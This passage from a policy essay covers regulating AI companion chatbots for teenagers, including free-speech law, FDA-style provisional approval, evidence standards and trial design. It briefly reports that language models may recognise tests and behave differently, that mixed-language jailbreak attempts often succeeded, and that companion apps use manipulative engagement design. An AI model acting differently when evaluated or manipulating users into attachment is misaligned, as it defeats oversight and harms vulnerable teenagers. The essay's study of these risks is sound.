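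The dispute over intent may matter less if teenagers have a right to receive a chatbot's words, as Conway accepted they might for the purposes of this defence, because a law that withholds those words would then burden speech whoever the speaker is. The next test could be a suit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

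### Rules on design, and rules for minors

The outcome of a challenge to a speech law usually depends on how strictly the court reviews it. If the law restricts speech based on its content, the government must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. California failed that test in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when the Supreme Court struck down its ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state could not prove that the games caused harm, and the Court held that uncertainty in the evidence counted against the state. This is a problem for provisional approval, which is meant for features whose effects are not yet known.

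A law that restricts speech without regard to its content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to advance an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Suggestive but incomplete evidence is more likely to satisfy this test than strict scrutiny.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) broadened the use of the intermediate test. Texas had required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3, reasoning that minors have no right to such material and that the burden on adults was incidental. The ruling supports age checks for sexually explicit chatbots, but gives much less support to withholding a friendly chatbot that remembers a pupil's exams, because minors have a right to ordinary conversation.

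Lower courts have since divided over youth laws that go beyond pornography. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked Virginia's one-hour default limit on social media for under-16s (Kalau 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). In June another blocked Nebraska's age-verification and parental-consent rules but left a dashboard for parents in place (MediaPost 2026, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*). States have won other cases. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio's social media law in June, a decision Techdirt attacked as moral panic. The Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its restrictions on children's accounts (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*), and the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a law requiring parental consent for app downloads (Law360, *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification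 Law Stand*). Several of these rulings concern only whether a state may enforce its law while the case continues.

The decision closest to companion design came on 5 August 2026, when Judge Edward Davila refused to block key parts of California's law on "addictive feeds". He reasoned that a platform makes an expressive value judgment when it bans self-harm content, but not when it predicts what will keep a user watching, and he called the resulting feed "merely a mirror" of the user's interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

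Memory fits that reasoning fairly well. It feeds a teenager's own disclosures back into the conversation, and an official can check whether it is switched off without reading any replies. Messages sent while the app is closed are similar. Affection and flattery are different because nobody can identify them without judging the words, and New York's ban on personal opinions and emotional appeals has the same weakness. A company could even use Davila's distinction to argue that training a chatbot to be kind is a value judgment too. Eric Goldman's blog rejects the distinction between an app's design and its content, arguing that one cannot describe a defect in an app without discussing what the app does.

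### Would Bernstein's framework survive?

Bernstein writes that the framework "can withstand First Amendment and Section 230 scrutiny" (Section 230 is the federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post). The brief's evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. The brief says courts have declined to treat companion output as protected speech, but it bases this only on *Garcia*, where the judge postponed the question. It also cites the March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor through defective design. That was a suit for damages after an injury, and a jury does not decide whether a licensing law is constitutional.

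The argument that courts would apply intermediate scrutiny to functional design is stronger, and the California ruling has since strengthened it. But Bernstein's framework covers more than functional design. A company would have to prove before launch that its chatbot does not displace human relationships, which depends heavily on what the chatbot says, and the brief does not address prior restraint. An order to disable a design feature after evidence of harm would probably survive a court challenge. Requiring approval of the whole chatbot before launch looks like the most vulnerable part of the framework.

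A legislature could lower the risk by requiring companies to give notice instead of obtaining a licence. Companies that want to test a new drug in people for the first time must file their plans with the FDA and may start 30 days later unless the FDA objects. A law on AI companions could apply the same rule to memory and unprompted messages only, and require the regulator to defend any objection in court. The regulator would lose some leverage, because companies could go ahead if it did not respond.

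Requiring studies also raises a free speech problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make online companies report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because that compelled them to give opinions. A requirement to measure loneliness and hours of use would be easier to defend, since companies would be reporting facts.

### Federal override of state laws

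Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. The House voted in 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and called for a draft bill to override them. The bill was not to override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety.

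The child-safety exemption limits what the draft bill may propose, but the order sets no matching limit on the task force's lawsuits. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and California and New York both enacted their chatbot laws after this one was issued. A provisional scheme would have a good claim to the exemption if it applied only to minors, but it would be easier to challenge if it also made companies change a chatbot for adults.

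Placing AI companions under the FDA could also override state law, because the medical device statute bars states from adding requirements that differ from the federal ones for a device. If Congress declared companion features to be medical devices, companies would argue that a provisional federal approval overrode New York's ban, unless the new law expressly preserved stricter state rules.

### The European Union's AI Act

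The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by their use. Its high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not companionship. An ordinary AI companion therefore only has to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

Some companions would be in the Act's stricter high-risk class. A companion that inferred emotions from a user's voice would be high-risk, because the Act lists emotion recognition from biometric data, but one that inferred them from typed messages would not. A companion sold as a medical device would be high-risk if device law required an outside body to assess it. The Act also bans AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so it could apply to a companion that manipulated children into continuing to use it. However, the authority would have to prove the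 violation, and the company would not have to give it a study.

The Act's closest equivalent to supervised release is its regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox is a controlled setting, run by a national authority, in which a company can develop and test a system for a limited time under an agreed plan, including in real conditions. The authority can stop the testing if it finds serious risks that cannot be reduced. A company that follows the plan in good faith escapes fines under the Act but remains liable for damage. Outside a sandbox, the Act separately allows real-world tests of many high-risk systems for six months, extendable by another six. These tests require participants' informed consent and protection for those who are vulnerable because of their age.

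These rules would allow a supervised trial of a companion feature with teenagers. They do not make sale conditional on the trial's result, because sandbox testing happens before a product goes on sale and the Act requires no follow-up study afterwards. A company whose companion is not high-risk also has little reason to enter a sandbox, since it can sell the same feature without asking permission. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions in a non-binding resolution.

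## Evidence to require before release

The body that runs a provisional scheme needs an entry standard that specifies what evidence a company must submit before teenagers can use the feature. In two of its most disputed accelerated approvals, for Exondys 51 and Aduhelm, the FDA generously interpreted its own standard that a surrogate measure be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit.

### Two drugs approved on weak surrogates

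Exondys 51 treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease. Boys with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need, and usually lose the ability to walk by their teens. The drug is meant to restore some of the protein. After about three and a half years of treatment, the boys in the main study averaged less than 1% of the normal dystrophin level. Key FDA staff wanted at least 10%. In September 2016 Janet Woodcock, the head of the agency's drug centre, overruled them and granted accelerated approval, reasoning that even a small increase could help.

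The staff agreed that dystrophin matters but doubted that so little of it could change what happened to the boys, and there was no agreed minimum. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and regulatory circles about what predicts success after accelerated approval. The interviewees considered a large effect on the surrogate a good sign and a small effect a bad one.

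Biogen's drug Aduhelm clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped its two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. Fuller data later showed slower decline among high-dose patients in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was unsure. The agency still granted accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug cleared amyloid.

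Three advisers resigned. A congressional investigation later raised the possibility that the FDA had used the pathway because the drug's clinical results were too weak for full approval. Biogen gave up Aduhelm in 2024, before the confirmatory trial finished.

Aduhelm removed amyloid in both trials, yet patients did better in only one. Newer drugs that clear amyloid have slowed decline modestly, so amyloid removal had some value as a measure, but the FDA could not tell from it whether Aduhelm would help.

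Amyloid scans also did not measure harm. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, mostly without symptoms. Another Duchenne treatment, the gene therapy Elevidys, received accelerated approval in 2023 because it made muscles produce a shortened form of dystrophin. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that several children died after treatment. A muscle biopsy can show whether the protein is present, but it cannot predict liver failure, which the FDA later added to the drug's label as a serious risk.

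An early measure for a companion feature would have to predict how a teenager's life changes when the feature is switched on. The regulator should decide beforehand how large a change counts, and harm needs separate tests.

### What trials have found in adults

The two strongest experiments on chatbots and emotional wellbeing date from 2025, and both enrolled adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 participants, whose average age was 40 and who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

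The differences between the groups were tiny. After adjustment for how long they talked, people who used voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely on a four-point scale than those who used text. That is about a twentieth of the standard deviation of scores at the start of the trial (0.77). Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than free conversation did.

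Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell a little across the whole sample. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out the season or holidays as the cause.

The most quoted result of Fang and colleagues' month-long study is that people who talked to ChatGPT longest each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores but did not assign how long each person used ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether longer use caused these outcomes. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day. In the other half of the project, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI used automated classifiers to analyse over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, so an average over all users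 could hide harm to that group.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing a companion feature. They adjusted the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions that differed in warmth by measured amounts. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, professed feelings and showed an interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal matters or British politics) and whether the model had access to the user's earlier chats.

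On 100-point scales, people found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the distant ones, but no more helpful. They felt 10.3 points better understood and were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. The extra appeal fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. The feeling of being understood also declined over the month, but sadness at parting grew, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern known from research on addiction. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

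In one trial, giving the model access to earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. This is the closest thing to a randomised test of memory, the feature with the strongest case for a provisional licence. But a month of short chats may be too little for memory to matter, and stronger models have since replaced the one tested.

Chatbots built for therapy have done better. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. The gains were largest at about eight weeks, and there was no substantial effect three months after treatment. The paper also cites a trial of 210 people using Therabot, a generative AI chatbot trained on dialogues written by clinicians,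 in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell significantly. During that trial, staff read every message in near real time, which no company does for millions of teenagers.

These results provide little evidence about 14-year-olds. On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's transcript, committee member Chevon Rariy, a clinician, said there were no data on such devices specifically for children.

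### Early measures a company might offer

Time spent is the easiest measure to collect but a poor sign of benefit. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's wish for more AI companionship grew while their enjoyment fell. Companies can also increase use in ways unrelated to wellbeing. Rauh and colleagues found manipulative design in all five companion apps they tested. For example, Linky offers daily tasks and slot-machine games, and HiWaifu suggests similar characters whenever the user closes a chat.

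FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) acknowledges that the relationship between engagement and clinical outcomes may not be well understood. Rariy suggested that it might be curved, with too little use having no effect, moderate use helping and heavy use doing harm. If so, a regulator could not tell whether an increase in use was helpful without knowing the user's starting level. Very long sessions are still worth reporting as a warning sign.

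Scales of emotional dependence are more useful, mainly as evidence of harm. They measure whether a person feels a need for the chatbot or distress when separated from it. Kirk and colleagues showed that a chatbot's design can affect a related measure, sadness at parting, within weeks. But they also point out that attachment deepens in healthy human relationships, so a rise need not be bad. The evidence linking these scores to anything else comes from adults who answered all the questions within the same month. Neither trial followed people for years to see whether high scorers lost friends or became depressed.

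Companies can also test chatbots with simulated teenagers. In one set of simulations that BN and colleagues describe, virtual users with mental health problems talked to popular character chatbots, and 34.4% of the interactions led to measurable deterioration. This result shows how the chatbots behave with a scripted vulnerable user, but not how a real one would respond. Simulation lets a company test thousands of dangerous situations without exposing a child to them, but it may make the product look safer than it is. Joyce Ho, another committee member, warned that language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

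Crisis-response accuracy is the share of conversations about suicide or self-harm in which the chatbot responds safely. One open benchmark, VERA-MH, has some validation. Licensed clinicians who scored the same conversations agreed fairly well with each other (0.77, where 1 is perfect), and an AI judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. These results show that the scoring is consistent, but not that teenagers who use a high-scoring chatbot are safer. A regulator doesn't need to wait for that evidence before acting on a failure, because helping a child plan a suicide is wrong whatever the chatbot's average effect on wellbeing.

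A company needs many tests to show that a chatbot rarely fails. If a chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate still consistent with a perfect score, roughly 3/*n*. BN and colleagues propose testing 360 crisis scenarios. A chatbot that passed every one could still fail in up to 0.8% of real crisis conversations, or 83 in 10,000. To show a rate below 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

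Those tests would also have to resemble real use. In one study of medical language models, median safety scores fell from 9.5 to 5.0 as adversarial conversations went on. In another study, attempts to bypass the safeguards succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% of the time when users mixed languages, as many bilingual teenagers do. A chatbot with memory needs tests that start from weeks of stored conversation, because a child's fifth hint about self-harm may mean something different from the first.

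A poorly chosen score can hide failure too. BN and colleagues ran four models through 250 scenarios from a structured trauma treatment in which patients deliberately relive the memory. All four scored 0.91 or higher for acknowledging the patient's feelings. At the highest severity, three of them scored between 0.22 and 0.33 for whether the response was therapeutically appropriate, partly because they soothed patients and inserted crisis hotlines in the middle of the exercise. A companion is not a therapist, and a regulator might well prefer that it suggest a hotline too often rather than too rarely. But if a company measured quality by warmth, nearly every chatbot would pass.

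The last candidate is a short trial in adults. If it shows that a feature does harm, that is a good reason to keep the feature from children. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen urged the FDA to demand proof in adults first for autonomous therapy tools. But a good result in adults is much weaker evidence for teenagers. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist on the committee, noted that a 40-year-old in therapy will function much the same at 42, whereas a 14-year-old may develop differently by 16. An eight-week trial in adults can't show such effects on development.

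### The dispute over comparison groups

The FDA usually expects a double-blind trial with a placebo for digital psychiatric treatments, because psychiatric patients often improve on placebo. Pamela Scott, who leads the agency's psychiatric devices team, asked the committee what a sham chatbot should look like and how to match the time and attention users receive.

Much of the existing evidence comes from comparing a chatbot with a waiting list, including Therabot's gains, the best evidence for generative AI in this field. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, objected that something is always better than nothing, and that a walk would also look effective in such a comparison. He wanted chatbots compared with other digital tools, such as a mindfulness app or a bot that chats about the weather. Dorsey said that waiting lists overstate the effect, and suggested giving participants a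 basic app with wellness advice and adding the chatbot for only some of them, so that nobody could be sure which version was the real treatment.

Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, thought the comparison should depend on what the company claims. A company that says its chatbot can replace a therapist should test it against therapy. If the company claims only that the chatbot is better than waiting, a waiting list may be a fair comparison. Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products, sorted its studies by type of comparison and saw no fully consistent pattern, so waiting lists may inflate results less consistently than critics assume.

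The committee did not agree on an alternative to waiting lists, which, according to the summary, "may not be ideal". The signed minutes, FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), record support for stronger comparisons, functional outcomes and measuring how often a device misses safety events.

For a companion feature, Arean's rule points fairly clearly to a comparison with the same chatbot with that feature off, since the company is asking to switch on only one function. This matches time and attention better than a waiting list does, and Kirk and colleagues showed that it works. Blinding would be imperfect, since a teenager will notice whether a chatbot remembers last week. The comparison would also miss any crowding out of friends that happens equally with or without memory. Detecting that would require a group that goes without the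 chatbot, and it would be hard to keep teenagers in that group.

Members also disagreed about how much to leave until after approval. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist, worried that the committee was setting so many requirements that no product would ever be approved. He suggested that companies collect the more elaborate outcomes, such as whether patients have more friends, from perhaps 10% of users each year after approval. Abrams had argued earlier that day that the FDA too often clears products and promises to study them later, and called this "a bad recipe" for this technology.

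Maddox's approach is close to conditional approval, but the discussion concerned adults with a diagnosis and a prescription. When the FDA turned to children, the panel fell silent. *A New Mental Health Rx?* (McKay, 2025) quotes the panel's chair, Ami Bhatt: "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." The minutes record a call for much stronger evidence for minors, including large, well-controlled trials with child mental health specialists. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, pointed out that some states already give young people free digital coping tools, which can help those whose parents will not consent to therapy.

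If lawmakers took the minutes literally, they would require the large trial before release, and approval would no longer be provisional. They can respect the concern within a provisional scheme only if they require some evidence from minors before release, gathered on a scale small enough to supervise.

### A specimen entry file

The file below covers one feature for users aged 13 to 17, a general chatbot's memory of personal matters. No regulator has adopted the file. The numbers are illustrative, and a real scheme would set them before the company collected any data.

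| Subject | Show before release | Leave to the follow-up study | Refuse release if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A named benefit, such as less loneliness, and the smallest change that would count | Whether the benefit lasts and extends to friendships and school | The company cannot name a benefit, or nobody can design a study to test it |
| Crisis response | About 3,000 varied test conversations, many with long stored histories and mixed languages, run by an outside tester | Rare failures in real use | Any reply encourages self-harm or urges the child to hide it, or missed warnings exceed the agreed limit |
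| Adults | A randomised trial with memory on or off, lasting at least three months | Nothing; the trial must be complete | Adults with memory on end up clearly lonelier or more dependent |
| Teenagers | A supervised pilot of about 300 volunteers for eight weeks, with parental consent and memory on or off at random | Effects on mental health and social development over years | Dependence rises with no gain on the named benefit, or independent reviewers trace a serious injury to the feature |
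| Company records | All internal research and incident reports on minors | Continued reporting | The company has withheld a relevant study |
| Version | The exact model, settings and memory system in the tests | The effect of later updates | The product for release differs materially from the one tested |

The adult trial should last three months because Arean advises following people for about that long and because, in the pooled analysis, early gains had faded three months after treatment. The trial should also measure people after they lose access to the feature, since Kirk and colleagues recorded the sharpest rise in separation distress as access was about to end.

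The pilot is the most contestable item. By the same arithmetic as for the crisis tests, a pilot of 300 teenagers with no serious injuries would rule out only harms that affect more than about one user in 100. In a randomised pilot, only half would have the feature, so the limit would be nearer one in 50. Suicide is far rarer, so no affordable pilot could rule out an increase in it. A pilot can detect common problems, such as children who cannot put the phone down or who stop talking to their parents. It would also show whether families agree to take part, which a regulator needs to know before relying on a larger study. New York would first have to exempt such trials from its ban on memory.

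Requiring companies to fill in the "benefit" column would exclude many features. A relationship-seeking chatbot would fail on Kirk and colleagues' results, because it increased attachment without any discernible gain in psychosocial health. Memory might do better, but the company would have to find a benefit that did not appear in a month of short chats with adults. Some companies would decide the feature was not worth the trouble for users under 18 and leave it off.

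The main justification for exposing children to an unproven product is the benefit they can expect in exchange for the risk. A regulator could drop the benefit requirement and ask only for evidence that the feature does no obvious damage. More features would meet that standard, but it would remove this justification.

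## Designing the required follow-up study

A company that received provisional release would have to give the regulator a study large enough to find harms that a pilot of 300 teenagers would miss. The protocol below continues the example of a general chatbot's memory of personal matters, for users aged 13 to 17. No regulator has adopted it, and its numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

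### The question and the margin

The study should be a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether teenagers who use the chatbot with memory on fare no worse than similar teenagers who use it with memory off. The regulator sets in advance the largest harm it will tolerate, called the margin, and the feature passes only if the results rule out a harm of that size.

In an ordinary trial, which looks for a difference between groups, a company could enrol too few teenagers, find no statistically significant difference and announce that memory is harmless. In a non-inferiority trial, a small sample leaves a wide range of possible effects, and the company fails if that range extends past the margin.

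The margin is 0.1 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Many questionnaires for teenagers use a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the margin would be one point. Therapy chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.19 standard deviations in pooled trials, so the regulator would tolerate a harm about half as large as that benefit. A margin of 0.05 would protect users better but would need four times as many participants.

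The company must also prove the benefit it named before release, using an ordinary test for a difference.

### What to measure

| Outcome | Measure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Peer subscale of the Loneliness and Aloneness Scale for Children and Adolescents | Dates from 1987, long before chatbots |
| Depression | Short Mood and Feelings Questionnaire, 13 items about the past two weeks | Screens for low mood but does not diagnose |
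| Sleep | PROMIS paediatric sleep questionnaire, plus the phone's record of night-time use | The phone shows when the screen was on, not when the child slept |
| Time with peers | Brief surveys several times a day, for one week at each stage | No standard scale, and the surveys are tiring |
| Self-harm | Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale | Teenagers may hide it, and researchers must act on some answers |

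Loneliness is the hardest outcome to measure fairly, because a teenager may count the chatbot as company. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites research in which some younger adolescents described chatbots as friends, much like their human friends. Such a child could truthfully report feeling less lonely while seeing fewer people. The questions should therefore ask specifically about people, and the pilot should check that the reworded scale still measures loneliness accurately.

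Companies' follow-up studies also need to word their self-harm questions the same way. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* (Parker, Nunns and colleagues, 2025) describes a large British trial of mindfulness lessons whose researchers wrote their own questions on self-harm. If every company did that, nobody could combine the results.

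### A working model in Bradford

The closest working model is the IRL Trial (for "in real life") in Bradford, England, which restricts teenagers' use of social media, rather than chatbots, to see whether their anxiety falls. The target is 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 in 10 to 12 secondary schools, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026). The researchers randomise 30 to 36 year groups so that every school has at least one restricted and one unrestricted year group.

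Pupils in both groups install the same app. For six weeks, it limits the restricted group's daily social media time and blocks their access to social media from 9 pm to 7 am, while for the other group it only records use. Pupils learn their group only after answering the first questionnaire and installing the app, according to Born in Bradford's *For partners, policymakers and wider stakeholders*, a page from the research programme that runs the trial. Restricted pupils can override the limits, but they earn tickets for a prize draw each day they don't.

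University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* reports that the limits do not apply to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, which many families rely on. The researchers expected to finish collecting data before Christmas 2026, ahead of the UK's ban on social media for under-16s, due in spring 2027. They aim to finish the analysis by mid-summer 2027.

The British government has also tried restrictions without waiting for a large trial. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), from its technology department, DSIT, is qualitative research with 13- to 17-year-olds. The pilot covered 309 households for a month, and all the groups reported improvement, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. But families who know they are in a restriction experiment may expect to feel better, and researchers cannot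 separate that expectation from the effect of the limits using the families' reports alone.

A chatbot company could copy Bradford's method of giving both groups the same app and hiding the allocation until after the first questionnaire. But Bradford's six weeks would be too short for a companion feature, whose effects on friendships may take a school year to appear.

### Choosing a design

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
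|---|---|---|
| Individual randomisation | A lottery turns memory on or off for each participant | Friends in different groups affect each other |
| Randomisation by school | Every participant in a school gets the same setting | Needs about three times as many teenagers |
| Random early access | More teenagers apply than the company may admit, and a lottery decides who goes first | The comparison ends when the waiting group gets access |
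| Withdrawal from current users | A lottery decides which existing users lose memory | Mixes the effect of the feature with the distress of losing it |
| Observational cohort | Researchers follow teenagers who choose for themselves | Users and non-users differ from the start |

A cohort study is the cheapest way to follow teenagers for years, but self-selection is a serious problem. Kim and colleagues showed 284 American adolescents and their parents two transcripts in which a chatbot answered a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas. One chatbot said it cared and would always be there, while the other gave similar advice but explained that AI has no feelings. The adolescents who preferred the affectionate version had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety. These teenagers would probably choose the warmest chatbots, and researchers could not easily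 tell how much of their loneliness predated the chatbots.

The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports a study that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and accounted for events such as break-ups and moves. Chatbot use at the start did not predict less loneliness at the end. The headline's claim that a chatbot "will just make you lonelier" is stronger than a cohort study can support.

A change in the law can create a better comparison. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children's mental health* (2026) announces a study of the UK ban that will draw on two decades of data. Mansfield's *Welsh youngsters to take part in study of under-16s social media* (2026) reports that research on the ban will involve more than 300,000 young people in Wales, England and Scotland. The UK also plans to restrict certain chatbot functions, according to the Science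 Media Centre, so researchers could study those restrictions the same way. But a national law applies to everyone of the same age at once, and other things change in the same year.

A withdrawal study, which takes a feature away from teenagers who use it, suits features that are already on millions of phones, because most teenagers who want a memory feature will have had it. Results from the first weeks would mostly reflect their reaction to losing it, since the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew sadder at parting as their access neared its end. The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025) also warns that removing a technology is not simply the opposite of using it. A regulator should use this design only for existing features and take the main measurement several months after removing the feature.

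For a new feature such as chatbot memory, random early access is the best choice. The regulator would already cap the number of users during a provisional release, and a lottery is a fair way to fill the places. Only teenagers who have asked for memory, and whose parents agree, should enter the lottery. If it included everyone and only half of the winners turned memory on, an effect of 0.1 would shrink to 0.05, and the trial would need four times as many participants to detect it. The waiting group would use the chatbot without memory for 12 months and then get access if the results allowed it.

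The company might add a third group that talks to people instead. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen peer, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a peer became less lonely. A trial that only compared memory on with memory off could not show that a human alternative works better. For minors, the researchers would have to supervise the pairing, perhaps within a school, so this group is worth adding mainly when the company claims that its product reduces loneliness.

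### How many teenagers

Two conventions set the sample size. Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect that is really there, usually 80%. Significance is the chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, usually 5%. For a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power. With *d* = 0.1, this comes to 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 1,570 teenagers per group. The same number gives a truly harmless feature an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.1.

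Randomising whole schools raises the number, because pupils in one school resemble each other and each adds less information. The multiplier, called the design effect, is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of participants per school and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98. The trial then needs about 4,680 pupils per group, in 47 schools.

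Parker and colleagues estimated these correlations from five British school trials. The median was 0.016 when pupils reported on themselves, and they suggest 0.04 as a practical upper limit. Using 0.04 would raise the requirement to about 7,800 per group. The median for teacher-reported outcomes was 0.092, partly because one teacher often rates a whole class. A school trial that relied on teachers to judge pupils' friendships would need about ten times as many participants as one that randomised individuals. When schools differ greatly in size, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends setting *m* to the size of the largest as the cautious choice.

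The researchers running the Bradford trial expect to be able to detect an effect of about 0.15 with 12 schools. Without clustering, that takes roughly 700 pupils per arm. With 125 pupils in each year group and a correlation of 0.015 within year groups, it takes about 2,000 per arm, or 4,000 in all, which is close to the planned number.

Rare events need a different formula. To detect a rise in the yearly rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs

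*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If a serious event such as a hospital visit for self-harm rises from 0.5% to 0.75% a year, the study would need about 15,600 participants per group to detect the increase.

| Change to detect, individuals randomised | Each group | Each group, allowing for 20% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 390 | 490 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 1,960 |
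| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,280 | 7,850 |
| Self-reported self-harm, from 15% to 18% | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Serious event, from 0.5% to 0.75% a year | 15,600 | 19,500 |
| Suicide, from 1 to 2 in 10,000 a year | 235,000 | 294,000 |

The 20% allowance follows *Three cluster randomised controlled trials in Portugal, Czechia and the United Kingdom*, a protocol for testing a social play programme in schools.

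The usual 80% power is too low for this trial because the memory feature must pass separate tests on loneliness, depression, sleep and time with peers. If a harmless feature had an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests were independent, it would pass all four only 41% of the time. The scores are correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but the risk of failing by chance would still be large. With 95% power on each test, the chance of passing all four rises to at least 81%. That takes 2,600 teenagers per group, or 3,250 allowing for dropout, so the company should enrol 6,500 in total.

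The average could still hide harm to the most vulnerable teenagers. A random sample of 6,500 would include only about 1,300 from the loneliest fifth, so if that group matters most, recruiters should enrol extra lonely teenagers and weight the results to match the population.

### Friends, dropout and novelty

Participants influence each other, which researchers call contamination. A teenager whose companion lacks the memory feature might borrow a friend's account or open a rival app that has it. The two groups then become more alike, which helps the company in a non-inferiority trial because it only has to show that the feature is not meaningfully worse.

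Suppose a companion's memory feature causes harm equal to the study's margin of 0.10 standard deviations. With 2,600 teenagers per group, the feature should pass only 2.5% of the time. If a fifth of the comparison group uses the same feature elsewhere, the measured harm falls to 0.08 and the chance of passing rises to 11%. If half of them do, the chance is 44%. Recruiting more teenagers raises the chance of wrongly passing further, because it gives a more precise estimate of the diluted harm, which is below the margin.

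The protocol should therefore record the use of rival chatbots, as the Bradford app records social media use. The Bradford app runs only on each pupil's main phone, and questionnaires cover laptops and tablets, so any trial would miss some use of rival chatbots. The protocol should also require the feature to pass two analyses, one comparing everyone as assigned and one estimating the effect on teenagers who kept to their assignment.

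Friends can also pass on the harm. If a girl whose companion has memory stops going out, her friend in the comparison group loses company too. Both become lonelier, and the trial shows no difference. Randomising by school would reveal this but require about three times as many participants. A compromise that needs fewer is to let teenagers enrol with up to three friends and give the whole group the same setting. With four in a group and a correlation of 0.1 between friends' scores, the trial would need 30% more participants than if it randomised individuals (a design effect of 1.3). Adjusting for each participant's starting score would more than offset this increase, since it cuts the required number by about a third if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.6.

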